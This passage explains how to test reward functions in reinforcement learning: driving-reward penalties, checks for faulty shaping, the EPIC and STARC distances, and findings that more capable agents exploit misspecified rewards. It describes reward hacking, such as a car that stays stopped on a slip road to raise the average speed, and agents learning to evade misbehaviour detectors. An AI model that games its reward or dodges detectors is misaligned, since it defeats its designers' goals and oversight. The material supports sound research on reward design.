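so the car should set off whenever p is above about 33 per cent. Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the two rewards that had passed. The more cautious one favoured driving even with a crash about every kilometre, some 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. To hold the car in the example to that teenager's standard, the designer would need a penalty of about 2 million.

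A beginner facing such a penalty may learn never to move, like the soccer robot that stood still. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues would keep the full penalty in the task reward, but start training with a small one and raise it as the driving improves. This shaping is temporary, so training ends with the reward the designer intended. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers on autonomous driving paid too little attention to designing rewards.

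### Six tests

A designer should first score the trained agent on the task reward alone. If its shaped return rises during training while its task return falls, the shaping is probably at fault. If both stay low, the agent may not have learned yet. Only three of the eight driving papers with shaping reported returns, so readers could hardly tell whether frequent crashes came from the reward or from poor learning. A sparse task reward leaves the same doubt, because an untrained agent and one that has learned to circle for the shaped reward both score 0. The designer can then score a demonstration of competent behaviour on the shaped reward. If circling scores higher than the demonstration, more training won't help. This test doesn't detect faults in the task reward itself.

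Next, she can look for cycles with a positive net reward. In a small grid, a program can check every cycle. In a large task, she can record when the agent returns to roughly the same state and add up the reward it collected in between. This catches circling and waiting, which is a cycle of one step. It misses loops the agent hasn't found yet and faults that involve no loop, such as falling over early to avoid penalties. A positive cycle can also be a false alarm, because its reward may be too small to make delaying the goal worthwhile.

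The comparison of crashed and parked cars requires no training. The designer writes down a few good and bad trajectories, including the easiest ways to collect each bonus, and adds up the rewards for each. This would have caught the faults in seven driving rewards in an afternoon. It misses faults that appear only in trajectories nobody thought of or layouts nobody tried. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program picks the environments in which to test a reward. One useful environment was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash. A simple measure of difficulty had rated some of the useful environments as easy.

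*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison beyond a few pairs with a metric that scores how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. The score may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what she wants.

A designer can vary the discount factor γ and the length of the episode to see how much the effect of a reward depends on them. In the driving example, a car at 60 kilometres an hour crashes after 30 seconds. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, the crash is 300 steps away when the car sets off, and its penalty is discounted to about 5 per cent of its size. A penalty that looks large enough in an undiscounted sum may therefore be much too small. A longer time limit will reveal an agent that waits beside the goal to collect a bonus.

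Recalculating the totals is safer than retraining and comparing scores, because slow learning can also lower a score. Booth and colleagues tested a reward that gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents did well with it at γ = 0.8 and very badly at γ = 0.99. The reward favours eating in both cases, so the trouble was probably slow learning. A penalty of 1 at nearly every step adds up to about −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, so an agent whose estimates start near 0 has to change them much more at the higher γ.

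The designer can also remove the shaping, or fade it out, and continue training on the task reward. If the agent changes its behaviour and its task return rises, the shaping was limiting its performance. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have no reward to learn from. An agent that has learned to ride a bicycle in circles far from its goal, for example, will earn 0 for everything it tries once the bonus is gone. Starting some episodes next to the goal would give it a chance to discover the task reward. Training a new agent without shaping avoids this problem, but in a sparse task that agent may never succeed.

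The last test is to watch the agent. This is the only one of these tests that can catch a fault in the task reward that nobody predicted, as it did with the boat in the lagoon. It works less well for small losses. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had seen such behaviour and tuned it away. But in one paper the car always kept to the middle of the track, where its reward was highest, and so never took the fastest line.

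A designer can also miss a bad reward because the agent behaves well. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

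Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly would be misleading. A potential can change every number and leave the optimal policies alone, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are nearly equal and lead to opposite behaviour. Gleave and colleagues therefore designed a distance called EPIC, which ignores potentials and scale. It first converts each reward R into a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

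where E is the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn at random. Suppose the designer raises the potential of s by 1. The first term drops by 1, and subtracting R(s, A, S′) puts the 1 back. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 adds γ to the first term and takes γ away from the second. The last term removes any constant. Two rewards that differ only by a potential therefore have the same standard form.

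EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and gives the distance as

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. In one small grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.27 between two rewards that had the same optimal policy when moves always succeeded. When moves could go wrong, one of the rewards made it worth taking a longer route to avoid a cliff, a difference that a designer would have missed by watching only agents whose moves never failed.

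Most learned rewards have no true reward to compare them with, but a designer who adds shaping to a task reward has the formulas for both the task reward and the shaped reward, which is their sum with the shaping included. If the distance between the two is 0, the shaping is potential-based, perhaps with a change of scale. She has to check separately that the potential counts as 0 when an episode ends.

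The result also depends on the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which was correct everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where the reward was higher than at the goal.

| Source of the sampled transitions | Distance from Mirage to the true reward |
|---|---|
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| Random moves | 0.017 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

Agents trained on Mirage performed badly, with an average true return of −30.4 instead of −5.2. The expert never went near the spot and random moves seldom reached it, so only the mixture exposed the fault. A sample can also be too broad. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standard form evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its outputs are unreliable.

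A small EPIC distance guarantees a limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. Even in the most favourable case, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of about 1 per step, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 16.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) tightened this with a family of distances that also ignore a second harmless change, which is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss, a reward of 10 for the win and 0 for the loss is worth the same as a reward of 5 for either. This change doesn't affect any policy's return, but EPIC may count it as a difference. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by such moves, potential-based shaping and multiplication by a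 positive constant. STARC removes the first two differences, divides each resulting reward by its size to remove the third, and measures what is left.

A small STARC distance limits the loss for any pair of policies, whereas EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal ones. A large distance means that optimising the wrong reward can do badly in the worst case. But STARC requires the designer to know how actions lead from state to state, which EPIC doesn't.

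Neither distance shows whether a difference matters for the designer's purpose, because that depends on what she wants to preserve. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse and others, catalogues which changes to a reward are harmless, both for optimal policies and for other things one might calculate from the reward. In the ring of four states, a bonus of 2.5 made extra laps more attractive. This changed the order of some policies, so the shaped reward's STARC distance from the task reward is above 0, but leaving at once was still optimal. A positive distance is therefore a reason to run the other tests, but it doesn't prove distortion by itself.

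### Better learners, worse behaviour

A reward can pass all these tests with one agent and fail with a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards, scored the agents on the true rewards, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

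With five of the nine rewards, the true score fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these cases the behaviour changed abruptly. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and should have kept journeys short, but its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped the car permanently on the slip road. For example, ten cars might be driving at 20 metres per second when an eleventh waits to join. If it merges and slows everyone to 17, the average speed is 17. If it stays stopped, the average is 200/11, or about 18.2, so the agent earns a higher reward even though its car never completes the journey.

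The other four rewards did not cause this harm as networks grew, so a better learner doesn't always make a faulty reward more harmful. The insulin case also depends on whose goal counts as the true one, because larger networks did reduce the patient's health risk, which their reward measured, and did worse only on the cost of treatment. But longer training caused trouble in Riverraid even though larger networks had not. With one reward, the true score first rose and then fell, so a designer who tested that agent early would have seen nothing wrong.

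The correlation between the faulty reward and the true one doesn't give much warning either. In most of the tasks it was positive, even for agents already exploiting the difference between the two. The correlation describes an agent's usual behaviour, while training favours the behaviour with the highest reward, which may be very unusual. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point about systems that generate answers to prompts. It treats the reward as a mixture of true quality and an irrelevant feature, and includes an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers although the reward had seemed to predict them well.

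A designer therefore has to repeat her tests whenever she moves to a stronger learner, as the audit of coding tests for language models also suggested. Pan and colleagues tried to automate part of this work with detectors that compare a new agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people have already checked. They tested three detectors in detail on five of their traffic and COVID tasks, measuring how often each gave a bad agent a higher alarm score than a good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The results ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector fell below 60 on at least one task. Using a detector's alarms as a penalty in training would also be risky, because the agent could learn to avoid the alarm without giving up the behaviour.
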